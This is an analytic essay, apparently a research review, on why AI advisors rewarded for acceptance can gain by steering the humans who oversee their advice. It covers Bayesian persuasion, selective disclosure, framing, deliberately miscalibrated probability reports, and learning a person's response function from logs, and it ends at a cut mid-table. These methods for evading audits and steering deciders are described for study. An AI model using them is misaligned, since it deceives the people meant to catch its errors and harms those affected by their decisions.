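# Incentives for AI advisors to influence the people who decide whether to rely on them

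## Why an advisor gains from being followed

An AI advisor recommends, predicts or explains, but leaves the final decision to a person, the decider, who can accept or override its advice. A doctor may ask one for a diagnosis, a judge may look at a risk score before setting bail, and a lender may see an estimate of whether a borrower will repay. Organizations keep a decider partly because the law sometimes forbids full automation, and partly to catch the advisor's mistakes.

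Developers tune an advisor to score well on some measure. If the score depends on people following the advice, it can rise because the advice improves or because the decider follows more of it. Influencing the decider can weaken the check on the advisor, since the decider is the person whose job is to catch its errors.

### The doctor and the screen

A dermatologist who has formed a view of a case can keep or change it after seeing an AI system's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians did this with CORA, a system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. The physicians got 70.8% of questions right alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

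People already use AI advisors routinely outside the laboratory. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC News finding that about 65% of US doctors use OpenEvidence, a free chatbot funded partly by pharmaceutical advertising, and that they used it in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes the setting as a repeating cycle. A case arrives, the AI suggests an action, and the person decides what to do and then sees the result. Over many rounds, the person forms a view of when the AI deserves trust and develops a general tendency to follow it, which is what reliance means here. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts only the cases where the AI's suggestion differs from the person's own view,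 because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person is following the AI.

Learning-to-defer systems divide cases between an AI and a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) that these systems usually treat the expert's behaviour as fixed. An advisor, however, can change the behaviour of the person it advises.

### The arithmetic of acceptance

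Let *a* be the probability that the decider accepts the advice, *p* the advisor's accuracy, and *q* the decider's accuracy when working alone. Suppose, to begin with, that acceptance has nothing to do with who happens to be right. The joint outcome, meaning the quality of the final decision, is then

J = a·p + (1 − a)·q

This simplifies the team utility in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which also includes penalties for mistakes and for the effort of solving the case oneself.

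If an advisor is right 80% of the time, the decider alone is right 70% of the time, and the decider accepts half the advice, their joint accuracy is 75%. If the decider accepts all the advice, joint accuracy rises to 80%, although the advice is no better. To gain the same five points with acceptance still at one half, the developers would have to raise the advisor's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

An extra percentage point of advisor accuracy adds *a* points to the joint result, and an extra point of acceptance adds *p* − *q*. With the numbers above, those are 0.5 and 0.1, so a point of accuracy improves the joint result five times as much as a point of acceptance. But accuracy may be far harder to raise than acceptance, which might need only a change of wording. Improving the advice also helps less when people accept it less often. At 10% acceptance, an extra point of accuracy adds no more than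 an extra point of acceptance.

If the advisor is right only 60% of the time and the decider is still right 70% of the time, accepting half the advice gives a joint accuracy of 65%, and accepting all of it gives 60%. An advisor rewarded for joint accuracy now gains when the decider ignores it, while one rewarded for acceptance still gains each time its advice is accepted. With the 80% advisor, both rewards favoured more acceptance, so nobody could have told them apart from the behaviour they encourage.

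*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related case, yes-or-no tasks in which overriding the AI means giving the opposite answer, so 1 − *p* replaces the decider's own accuracy *q*. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their accuracy rises linearly with acceptance for any AI that is right more than half the time. The same improvement in accuracy can therefore come from very different changes in the decider. Suppose the AI is 70% accurate and the decider starts at 50% acceptance and 50% accuracy. One hypothetical explanation cuts acceptance to 30%, and all the advice the decider still accepts is correct. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and all the remaining overrides are mistaken. Both bring accuracy to 60%.

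Most real deciders do not accept advice entirely blindly. When physicians in the CORA study started out wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they started out right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, though far from perfectly. Other deciders show less discernment. In one comparison in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians followed the plans that the AI mentioned about as readily when the advice was poor as when it was good.

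When deciders can tell good advice from bad, a well-meaning optimizer should aim for selective acceptance rather than full acceptance. If the 80% advisor and the 70% decider make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right in 94% of cases. A decider who always knew whom to believe would therefore score 94%, 14 points more than one who always accepted the advice. In practice nobody gets near 94%, and the incentive to seek full acceptance often remains. The rates that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA alone was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, somewhat above the physicians' assisted score on the whole set. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, summarizes randomized trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with an AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.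 A developer looking only at accuracy would take such results as a reason to make doctors agree with the AI more often.

### Four things a reward can count

Much depends, then, on what the developers reward. The table uses the simple model, with blind acceptance.

| What the reward counts | Advisor 80% right, decider 70% | Advisor 60% right, decider 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | Acceptance makes no difference | Acceptance makes no difference |
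| A good joint outcome | More acceptance pays | Less acceptance pays |
| Acceptance itself | More acceptance pays | More acceptance pays |
| A third party's gain | More acceptance pays, for the advice that profits the third party | The same |

Advisors are usually trained for standalone accuracy, but Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, argue that a less accurate model can be the better advisor if it is strong where a particular expert is weak. They propose training for the value that advice adds to the expert's decisions, using an estimate of how likely that expert is to accept it. The resulting advisor withholds advice that would not help, and learns to give advice that is both accurate enough and "inherently convincing". It is therefore still trained to persuade, though as a means to a better joint decision.

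A joint outcome can also include more than accuracy, such as the human's effort. In the 2020 model of Bansal and colleagues, a correct decision earns 1, a mistake loses β, and working the case out alone loses λ. A rational decider whose own accuracy is *q* accepts the AI's recommendation whenever the AI's confidence reaches *q* − λ/(1 + β). If the decider is never wrong, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the threshold is 75%. On these terms, following an AI that errs one time in five is better than relying on an infallible human, because it saves the human's effort. A higher λ lowers the threshold, so whoever sets λ also decides how much acceptance the advisor should seek.

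Training a model to maximize expected team utility did not reliably improve the team's actual results. On a hospital-mortality dataset, a simple linear model trained this way had an expected team utility 0.066 higher than the most accurate model, but the utility computed from actual right and wrong decisions fell from 0.8 to 0.765. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a familiar mismatch between performance measures. A claim that a model was optimized for the team therefore does not guarantee that the team will make better decisions.

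Developers may be tempted to train an advisor to get its advice accepted because acceptance is easy to count. A click records it, and some commercial products learn from these clicks.

A third party can also gain when an advisor is followed, as a U.S. criminal case shows. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), Practice Fusion, a company selling software for patient records, admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to build an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and it had advertised the return the drug company could expect. The pop-up alerts used no trained AI. Doctors still made every decision, so the payment made commercial sense only if enough of them followed the alerts.

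### The channels of influence

An advisor has several ways to move acceptance, and none of them requires a false statement.

The most obvious way an advisor can influence the decider is through the content of its advice. In the sepsis study, clinicians chose from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the AI named some of the combinations. If people default to the options an advisor mentions, leaving one out matters nearly as much as including one, and an omission is much harder for the decider to notice.

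In the models, an advisor can influence the decider most directly through its stated confidence. With the 75% threshold above, raising the displayed figure from 74% to 76% makes the decider accept the same recommendation they would otherwise override. The decider in that model takes the figure at face value. Real people follow stated confidence less strictly, but it does influence them, and Wolczynski and colleagues design their advisor around that effect.

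Explanations and citations also seem to make people more likely to follow advice, even when it is wrong. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The groups are small, and the supportive citations were not assigned at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Physicians also had some reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where they judged a citation supportive and on 65.8% of the others. Other studies found similar effects. According to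 *AI Consilium*, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown even though the explanations contained non-trivial errors, and Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased recommendations.

Timing also affects how much influence an advisor has. It can speak before or after the person has formed a view, or stay silent. People who have already committed to an answer tend to stay anchored to it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that gave advice only when the advice was likely to help. People made better decisions than they did with constant advice, and responded more positively to the advice they got. Restraint therefore both helped the people deciding and made the advisor more influential. In the Practice Fusion case, the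 government alleged that drug companies helped set the criteria for when an alert would appear, and sometimes drafted its wording.

Trust is the slowest channel. In the 2019 paper, Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI predicting hospital readmissions is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is more accurate overall, 98% against 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for them. Bansal and colleagues also tested a version of this in an online game, where paid workers learned when to trust an AI that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through, some workers got an update that was right 85% of the time but made mistakes in new situations. They did worse than with no update.

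People judge an advisor by its earlier advice, so an advisor with a long horizon has an incentive to consider how today's advice will affect how much a person relies on it later. Choosing advice partly for that effect is reliance-seeking. *When not to help* (2025) sets out a planning problem of this general kind. At each step, the AI either advises or withholds advice, and the person either follows or ignores any advice given. The model assumes that the advice is always correct, fixing *p*, the probability of correct advice, at 1. The optimizer therefore can't improve the advice and can only influence when the AI gives it and whether the person follows it.

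### Incentive and intention

An advisor's gain from acceptance is a fact about its reward and implies nothing about what the system is trying to do. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses causal diagrams to define this kind of gain precisely. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when controlling that variable is a means of getting reward. The paper's example is a content recommender that can gain by shifting its users' opinions.

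Such an incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the system's choice, through the variable, to the reward. For a medical advisor, the path would run from the advice to the doctor's acceptance, the treatment, and then the reward. If the advice is scored against an independent record of the truth, the path through acceptance disappears, which is why the first row of the table shows no effect. The path returns if that record is the diagnosis the doctor entered after reading the advice.

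Intention concerns the reasons behind a choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action guaranteed the same outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the neighbour's car parked beside it, even if he knows the car will burn.

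The test needs no access to a system's inner workings. One fixes the outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, which they told that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a caution about allergies. By the test, then, it had intended to get the user to medical help. This was an advisor shaping its answer around what the decider would do next, and few people would object to it. (Where such steering becomes manipulation is a harder question, and intention is only part of it.)

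The matching experiment for the dermatologist's screen would make it certain that the doctor will adopt whatever the system recommends, then check whether the system uses less confident phrasing and fewer citations. If it did, that would suggest they were there partly to win the doctor's acceptance.

Incentive and intention can each occur without the other. A reward may favour acceptance without training ever producing a system that exploits it, and a system may sway people through habits of phrasing it learned for unrelated reasons. In the opioid case, the people who designed the alert had the intentions. The results of the behavioural test can also be hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make a bomb.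 Ward and colleagues leave two explanations open. GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating, in which case the test result is wrong and there was no such intention. Or it may have recognized the instructions from the start, and the user's naming of the explosive shifted its priority from helpfulness towards avoiding harm. In that case the test result is right, and the teaching may have been intentional.

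## Theory: an advisor that chooses in advance what to reveal

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an advisor can steer a decider who reasons perfectly, starts with accurate beliefs and knows exactly how the advisor works. Before seeing any case, the advisor chooses a rule for what it will reveal in each possible case, then follows that rule and never lies. Several recent papers on AI advice start from this model and relax its idealizations one at a time.

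### Bayesian persuasion

The advisor and the decider start with the same prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible states of the world. The advisor then picks an information policy, which sets the probability of each message in each state, and the decider learns the policy. Chance determines the state, and the policy produces a message. The decider uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior and the message into a new belief, the posterior, and takes the best action given that belief. The advisor's payoff depends on the action and sometimes also on the state.

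Bayes' rule limits which beliefs the advisor can produce. The posteriors, weighted by how often each message comes up, must average to the prior. If guilt has a probability of 0.3, no policy can leave a judge at 0.5 every time. If some messages raise the judge's belief to 0.5, others must lower it below 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some policy produces it.

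They also show that the advisor loses nothing by sending only recommended actions, provided that following each recommendation is the decider's best choice given what it reveals (the obedience constraint). A rational decider then accepts every recommendation under both honest and self-serving policies, so the acceptance rate cannot be used to distinguish them. An advisor rewarded only for acceptance would have no reason to distort anything, because it could reach 100% acceptance by revealing everything or by recommending whatever the decider would have done anyway. The incentive to distort arises when the advisor gains from one particular decision, as the drug company behind the opioid alerts did.

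To find the advisor's best policy, let v(μ) be its expected payoff when the decider holds belief μ, and let τ(μ) be how often the policy leads to that belief. Starting from the prior μ₀, the most the advisor can get is

V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ)·v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ)·μ = μ₀

When there are only two states, a graph of the advisor's payoff against the decider's belief shows this simply. A policy that leads to two different beliefs earns an average payoff on the straight line between those two points on the curve. The best payoffs therefore follow a string pulled tight over the curve, and the advisor gains from persuasion if the string is above the curve at the decider's prior belief. Economists call this construction concavification.

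### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants convictions. He must report whatever his investigation finds, but he designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

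With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a complete one, she convicts 30% of defendants and is always right. The prosecutor does best with a partial investigation that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant then has a 0.5 probability of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty. On the plot, the prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The string rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between beliefs of 0 and 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

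The judge correctly convicts 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as with no advice. Her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones. She gains nothing because each flag leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so she would do equally well to ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when there are finitely many actions, an optimal policy generally leaves the decider indifferent between two of them whenever it leaves her uncertain about the state.

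### A stricter standard

The judge can do much better by committing in advance to a standard higher than 0.5. Suppose she sets it at 0.75 and the prosecutor knows this. To get any convictions, he now has to make sure that at least 75% of the defendants he flags are guilty. He still flags all 30 guilty defendants, but only 10 innocent ones. The judge convicts those 40 people and is right in 90% of all cases. With a standard of *t*, the prosecutor flags a share 0.3/*t* of defendants, so at 0.9 the judge would be right almost 97% of the time. As the standard approaches certainty, he has to reveal nearly everything.

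All of this gain comes from the prosecutor's response, so he has to believe the judge will keep to her standard. But once she receives a flag worth 0.6, she does better to convict, and if he expects her to do that, he will go back to weak flags. A written rule or a supervisor can hold her to the standard better than her own resolve.

A strict standard also backfires if the advisor has no better evidence to offer. Suppose the best test in existence flags half of all defendants, including every guilty one, and 60% of those flagged are guilty. A judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 is right 80% of the time with this test. A judge who insists on 0.75 acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time, the same as without the test. Organizations should therefore demand more than break-even confidence from an advisor that could supply better evidence and profits from holding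 it back, but not from one that is already doing its best. The two can be hard to tell apart because they can send identical flags.

### A misaligned AI and many facts

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, put an AI system in the prosecutor's place and give the person many questions to decide at once. There are *n* yes-or-no facts that only the AI can see. The person guesses every fact and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each fact the person guesses to be a yes, whether or not it is true. For example, the AI could be a garage's diagnostic system that makes money for each part the driver believes is worn out.

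Let R₀ be the person's expected score with no advice. If the AI uses a policy that is optimal for itself, the person's expected score is at most halfway between R₀ and the perfect score, *n*. If the AI has several optimal policies, this limit applies to the one that gives the person the highest expected score. Without advice, the person can expect to get at least half the facts right by guessing the likelier answer to each. R₀ is therefore at least *n*/2, so the AI's advice can raise the expected score to at most 3/2 of R₀.

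The proof bounds the combined score of the person and the AI. On each fact, they together score at most 2 points if the true answer is yes and at most 1 if it is no. Their combined expected score is therefore at most *n* plus the expected number of true yeses, so the higher the AI's expected score, the lower the maximum score the person can expect.

The second step sets a minimum on what the AI can secure. The AI could draw another list at random from the prior and show it to the person alongside the true list, without revealing which is real. Each list is equally likely to be the real one, so the person loses nothing by guessing yes wherever at least one of them has a yes. This policy gets the AI at least halfway from the expected number of true yeses to the most that the obedience constraints allow. The AI's best policy must do at least as well, and subtracting that amount from the combined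 limit leaves the person at most halfway to a perfect score.

The 3/2 is an upper limit on how much the AI will help. Even without the theorem, a person who knows the AI's policy and reasons correctly never expects to score below R₀, because they can always ignore the message.

If the facts are independent of one another, the person gains nothing. The AI can then treat each fact as the prosecutor treats guilt, flagging every true yes and enough false ones that a flagged fact has only a one-half probability of being a yes. If a fact is already more likely to be a yes than a no, the AI recommends yes every time. If the facts are nearly independent, so that every possible list has at least 90% of the probability it would have under independence, the person's score can rise by at most 20%.

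Correlation between facts helps the person because a recommendation about one fact also reveals information about the others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six facts in which the person gets 3.1 right on average without advice. If the obedience constraints applied to each fact separately, the AI could get 5.8 yeses. With its best policy for the whole list, it gets only 5, and the person gains the 0.8 that the AI loses, getting 3.9 right. For example, one of the AI's four messages narrows the possibilities to two lists that agree on the first four facts, so the person knows those four for certain.

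The ratio here is 39/31, or about 1.26. The highest possible ratio is between this and 1.5, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value as an open problem. In this favourable example, a system that knows every answer raises the person's accuracy from 52% to 65%.

### Deciders who give advice the wrong weight

People often give an algorithm's advice too little weight. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model such a decider as someone who moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the belief that the message warrants. If this person acts at a belief of *q*, the advisor needs a message strong enough to bring a perfect reasoner to

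μ₀ + (q − μ₀)/α

Suppose the judge has an α of 4/9 and still convicts at 0.5. The prosecutor now needs flags worth 0.3 + 0.2/(4/9) = 0.75. The judge is then right 90% of the time, as she would be with the strict standard, but her stubbornness needs no rule to enforce it. At an α of 2/7, only certainty will persuade her to convict, so the prosecutor reveals everything. Below 2/7, no evidence will persuade her, and she goes back to acquitting everyone.

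Pan and colleagues do not consider people who overreact, but the same formula suggests what would happen. With an α of 2, the judge would convict on a flag that meant only a 0.4 probability of guilt. She would convict 75 people out of 100 and be right only 55% of the time, well below her accuracy without the advisor.

An advisor that does not know α can learn it from the decider's choices. Pan and colleagues' algorithm begins with messages strong enough to persuade even a very stubborn person, and weakens them in small steps until one fails. It starts with strong messages because one that is slightly too strong loses the advisor little, while one that is slightly too weak loses the decision altogether. Its total loss over T rounds, compared with an advisor that knew α from the start, grows in proportion to log log T, which is still below 3 for a million rounds. The advisor therefore loses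 little by not knowing at first how stubborn the decider is, at least if stubbornness stays constant, as the model assumes.

### Framing

Wording can change the belief a person starts from. In *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), the advisor chooses a framing, such as a slogan, along with its information policy. The framing is the same in every case, so it carries no information about the case at hand. But it changes the decider's prior, so the decider starts from a wrong belief, even though they then update it correctly.

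In the paper's version of the courtroom, the true probability of guilt is 0.33, and the prosecutor's policy flags all the guilty and half the innocent. (The paper's wording swaps the two groups, but its figures fit only the policy described here.) A flag raises the judge's estimate of guilt to just under the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she convicts nobody. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises her prior from 0.33 to 1/3, the same flag brings her estimate to exactly 0.5, and she convicts about 66% of defendants.

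The nudge is tiny because the policy was already at the threshold. A larger one does more damage. In the original example, where the true probability is 0.3, if framing persuades the judge that it is 0.4, the prosecutor can flag two thirds of innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 77 of every 100 defendants and is right 53% of the time. A rational decider with an accurate prior can never do worse with advice than without it, but framing removes that guarantee by making the prior inaccurate.

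Dütting and colleagues also had language models look for framings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote and rewrote marketing text for a fictional clothing brand, starting from real text by Patagonia. After each attempt, GPT-5.2 estimated what the target customers would believe about the products, and a solver computed the best policy for offering discounts given those beliefs. The model writing the text then received the result as a score. Another check marked down unsound claims. Claude made bolder changes and reached the higher score.

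To test the belief estimates, the researchers asked 55 people to compare possible product types in pairs. GPT-5.2's estimates for the Patagonia text came very close to the group's, which is decent evidence that a language model can predict how people read a slogan. But the participants judged the starting text, and on behalf of an imagined customer, so the test is weak evidence that the optimized slogans would sell more jackets.

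### Choosing which facts to show

An advisor can mislead a person with true facts alone. Suppose the prosecutor has two witnesses and may call only one. Each witness independently points to guilt with probability 0.7 if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 if not. One incriminating witness, chosen at random, would raise the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict. But the prosecutor calls an incriminating witness whenever he has one. If the judge treats that witness as a random choice, she convicts 63% of defendants and is right less than 62% of the time. If she allows for how he chose, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.43 and acquits.

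Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, call these two kinds of reader naive and sophisticated. They study systems that pick a few items from a long file, such as a résumé or a medical record, and show their true values. The designers share the reader's goals, but the kind of reader still matters a great deal. Suppose a file holds two numbers and the system may show only one. A rule for choosing which to show can let a sophisticated reader deduce the other exactly. A naive reader doesn't make this deduction, and can do arbitrarily worse under the rule than if the system had always shown the same one of the two. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, and such a design is also far easier to compute.

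More information can leave naive readers worse informed. In a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, a naive reader formed more accurate beliefs about each home and its price when an algorithm showed up to ten features than when the reader saw all 43 features other than price. The algorithm had access to the price and chose features that would lead the reader to a good estimate. A seller could use the same method to make the reader's estimate too high. Guo and Spiess acknowledge in a footnote that a misaligned designer could deceive people this way, mostly by omission.

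### Advice that stops people looking

So far, the judge has had only her prior and the prosecutor's flags to go on. Most real decision-makers can also investigate for themselves. A doctor can order another test, and a loan officer can phone an employer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that accurate advice can make decisions worse by making further investigation seem unnecessary.

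In the main example, a patient has a mild condition (30% of cases), a severe one (10%), or one for which the treatment is harmful (60%). Treatment is worth 1 in mild cases, 3 in severe ones and −3 in harmful ones. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, before subtracting the effort of investigating, which is equivalent to 0.244. Then an AI system starts telling her, always correctly, whether the case is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it is not, treatment is now twice as likely to be harmful as mildly useful, and further tests are no longer worth the effort. She therefore stops investigating and does not treat, so she misses the mild cases she used to find. The average value of her decisions falls 17.6%, to 0.3.

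The doctor is better off, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost accuracy, but the patients bear the loss. The AI made no mistakes and had nothing to gain, and an audit of its advice would have found no problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that auditors also record how much testing and checking people do after they get advice.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of effort costs, it cannot happen when there are only two possible states. In their other detailed example, a doctor sorts patients into three urgent categories and a routine one, and the loss is only about 0.6%. They also show that wherever harmful advice is possible, making advice steadily more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them.

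The effect matters for reliance because the acceptance calculation treated the decider's own accuracy as fixed, and here advice reduces it. The AI in this model has no stake in the outcome, but an AI rewarded for acceptance would benefit, since a doctor who has stopped investigating finds fewer reasons to override it.

### Does a trained model commit to a policy?

Persuasion works as described only if the advisor sticks to a policy and the decider knows what it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases where law or procedure enforces it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling anyone.

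A trained model with frozen weights seems to fit the first half of the assumption even better. Its weights and instructions fix how likely each answer is to each input, and it cannot change them after looking at a case. An advisor that can send any message without penalty after seeing the facts is engaged in what economists call cheap talk, and usually has less influence over a rational decider. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication gives an advisor a better result than commitment does. The prosecutor can therefore get a rational judge with an accurate prior to convict at most 60% of defendants, but could exceed that limit with a judge who overreacts or whose prior the prosecutor has shifted.

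The second half of the assumption, that users know the advisor's policy, fits AI models badly. Developers often keep their models secret and replace them with new versions, and users cannot work out a model's policy from its weights even when they have them.

A track record may substitute for knowing how an advisor chooses what to reveal. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) models a decider who knows nothing about how a forecaster works and only checks its calibration, meaning whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. As long as the forecaster passes, the decider treats its forecasts as true probabilities. In one example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster that announces only 60% and 40% can also pass,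 by giving each forecast after a mix of wet and dry days, but one that announces 100% and 0% fails.

Jain and Perchet prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and who would lose enough by failing the test, can earn the full Bayesian persuasion payoff in the long run. The prosecutor could do this by forecasting a 50% chance of guilt for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40, which would be perfectly calibrated. If the decider skips the test and instead learns from which actions have turned out well, the forecaster can still guarantee at least the same payoff, and sometimes more, against a common class of such learning rules.

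Real tests also have to tolerate some error, and *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how an advisor would best use that tolerance. If the advisor's payoff depends only on the forecast, and the test averages the size of the errors, its best forecasts are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and accurate in between. An allowed average error of five percentage points would let the prosecutor forecast 50% for 70 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, and 0% for the rest. The judge would convict all 70 and be right in 60% of all cases, compared with 70% without advice. Feng and Tang point out that ordinary neural networks often show the same pattern of errors. Those networks were not trained to persuade anyone, so an auditor who finds the pattern in an advisor cannot conclude that its developers rewarded it for steering people.

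Freezing the model also delays the benefit of a strict standard. If developers trained it on judges who convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, its flags will still indicate only a 0.5 probability after a judge raises her standard to 0.75. She will then acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time, as before. Her accuracy will rise by the other 20 points only when the developers retrain the model against judges with stricter standards, so a single strict judge among thousands of lenient ones may never benefit.

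## Theory: an advisor that learns how a person responds

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the advisor commits to a policy in advance. But developers can retrain an AI advisor whenever they have new records of how people reacted to its advice. With those records, an optimizer can search for reports that lead people to the rewarded decision, whether or not the reports are true.

### The response function

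Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, treat the person as a function that turns reports into decisions. For each case, an algorithm works out the ideal decision *m* on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. It then reports a number *n*, which need not equal *m*. The decider sees *n* and some of the facts of the case, *x*, and makes a decision *y* on the same scale:

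y = g(n, x)

Here *g* is the decider's response function, and the algorithm's objective is to make the decision *y* equal the target *m*. The algorithm has full control if, in every case, some report would lead the person to choose *m*. Suppose a judge never goes above 0.7 for a certain kind of defendant, whatever the algorithm reports. The algorithm then cannot achieve a target of 0.8.

Discounting the advice protects a person much less than refusing to go beyond a limit. If the person's decisions change smoothly with the report, and extreme reports still lead to extreme decisions, the algorithm can bring about any target decision by exaggerating enough.

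Xu and Dean's main example is a loan manager who, like many people, treats high probabilities as lower than they are. They use a curve from psychology that is easiest to read in odds:

y/(1 − y) = δ · [n/(1 − n)]^γ

The manager has a δ of 1 and a γ of 0.5, so he acts on the square root of the odds he sees. An applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1. If the algorithm reports 0.8, the manager acts as if the odds were 2 to 1, a chance of 0.67, and lends more cautiously than is best for the company. To make him act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report a chance of 0.94, or odds of 16 to 1.

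The company gets the decision it wants by reporting a false probability. An auditor who looked only at the loans would find them well judged, but one who checked calibration would find that applicants reported to have a 94% chance of repaying did so 80% of the time. A model trained by trial and error on the manager's final decisions could also learn to report 94% without anyone writing down his response function.

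The same method can offset a preference for one group. In another of Xu and Dean's examples, a judge is more lenient towards women, and the ideal decision is 0.4 for both a female and a male defendant. The algorithm reports 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man, and the judge treats them equally. Many people would approve of that result, but the calculation works just as well if the target is whatever earns the developer the most money. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which the designer of a supposed decision aid secretly steers the outcome while the human judge remains accountable for it.

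### Learning from honest advice

The algorithm needs the response function to do all this. Xu and Dean show that developers can often recover it from past decisions, even if every past report was true.

Suppose two applicants look identical to the manager, but the algorithm has more information and honestly reports 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. He acts as if their chances were 0.5 and 0.67. He left even odds unchanged, so δ must be 1, and he turned odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1, so γ must be 0.5. These two values determine how he responds to any report about applicants who look like that. The developers can therefore calculate that a report of 0.94 will make him act as if the chance were 0.8, even though the algorithm has never exaggerated. To learn how he treats other kinds of applicant, they also need records that vary enough in the features he can see.

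Any system that logs advice alongside what people did with it collects data on how they respond. A hospital may record overrides to find the advisor's mistakes, but the log is also training data for an acceptance model, which predicts from past behaviour when a person will follow advice. Researchers have already fitted such models to real people's choices. A long record of honest advice is therefore weak evidence that the advisor's next version will be honest, because the same record is good data for learning to steer people.

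Real logs reveal less than the ones in the proof. Xu and Dean assume that the decider responds without random variation, that the developers know the general shape of the curve, and that decisions are numbers. An accepted or overridden recommendation shows only which side of a threshold the person was on, so the developers would need more logged decisions. But they would need less precision, since they would only have to move the person across the threshold.

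### When the decider notices

The loan manager misread probabilities and might have welcomed the correction. Xu and Dean next consider a decision-maker who deliberately disagrees with the algorithm and eventually notices what it is doing.

Suppose another manager wants to be generous to a certain group by acting on double their true odds of repayment. The algorithm's target is still the true odds. The manager and the algorithm take turns adjusting, each making the best response to the other's last move. The table shows this process for an applicant whose true chance of repayment is 0.8.

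| Round | Who adjusts | Reported chance | Manager multiplies the odds by | Chance he acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
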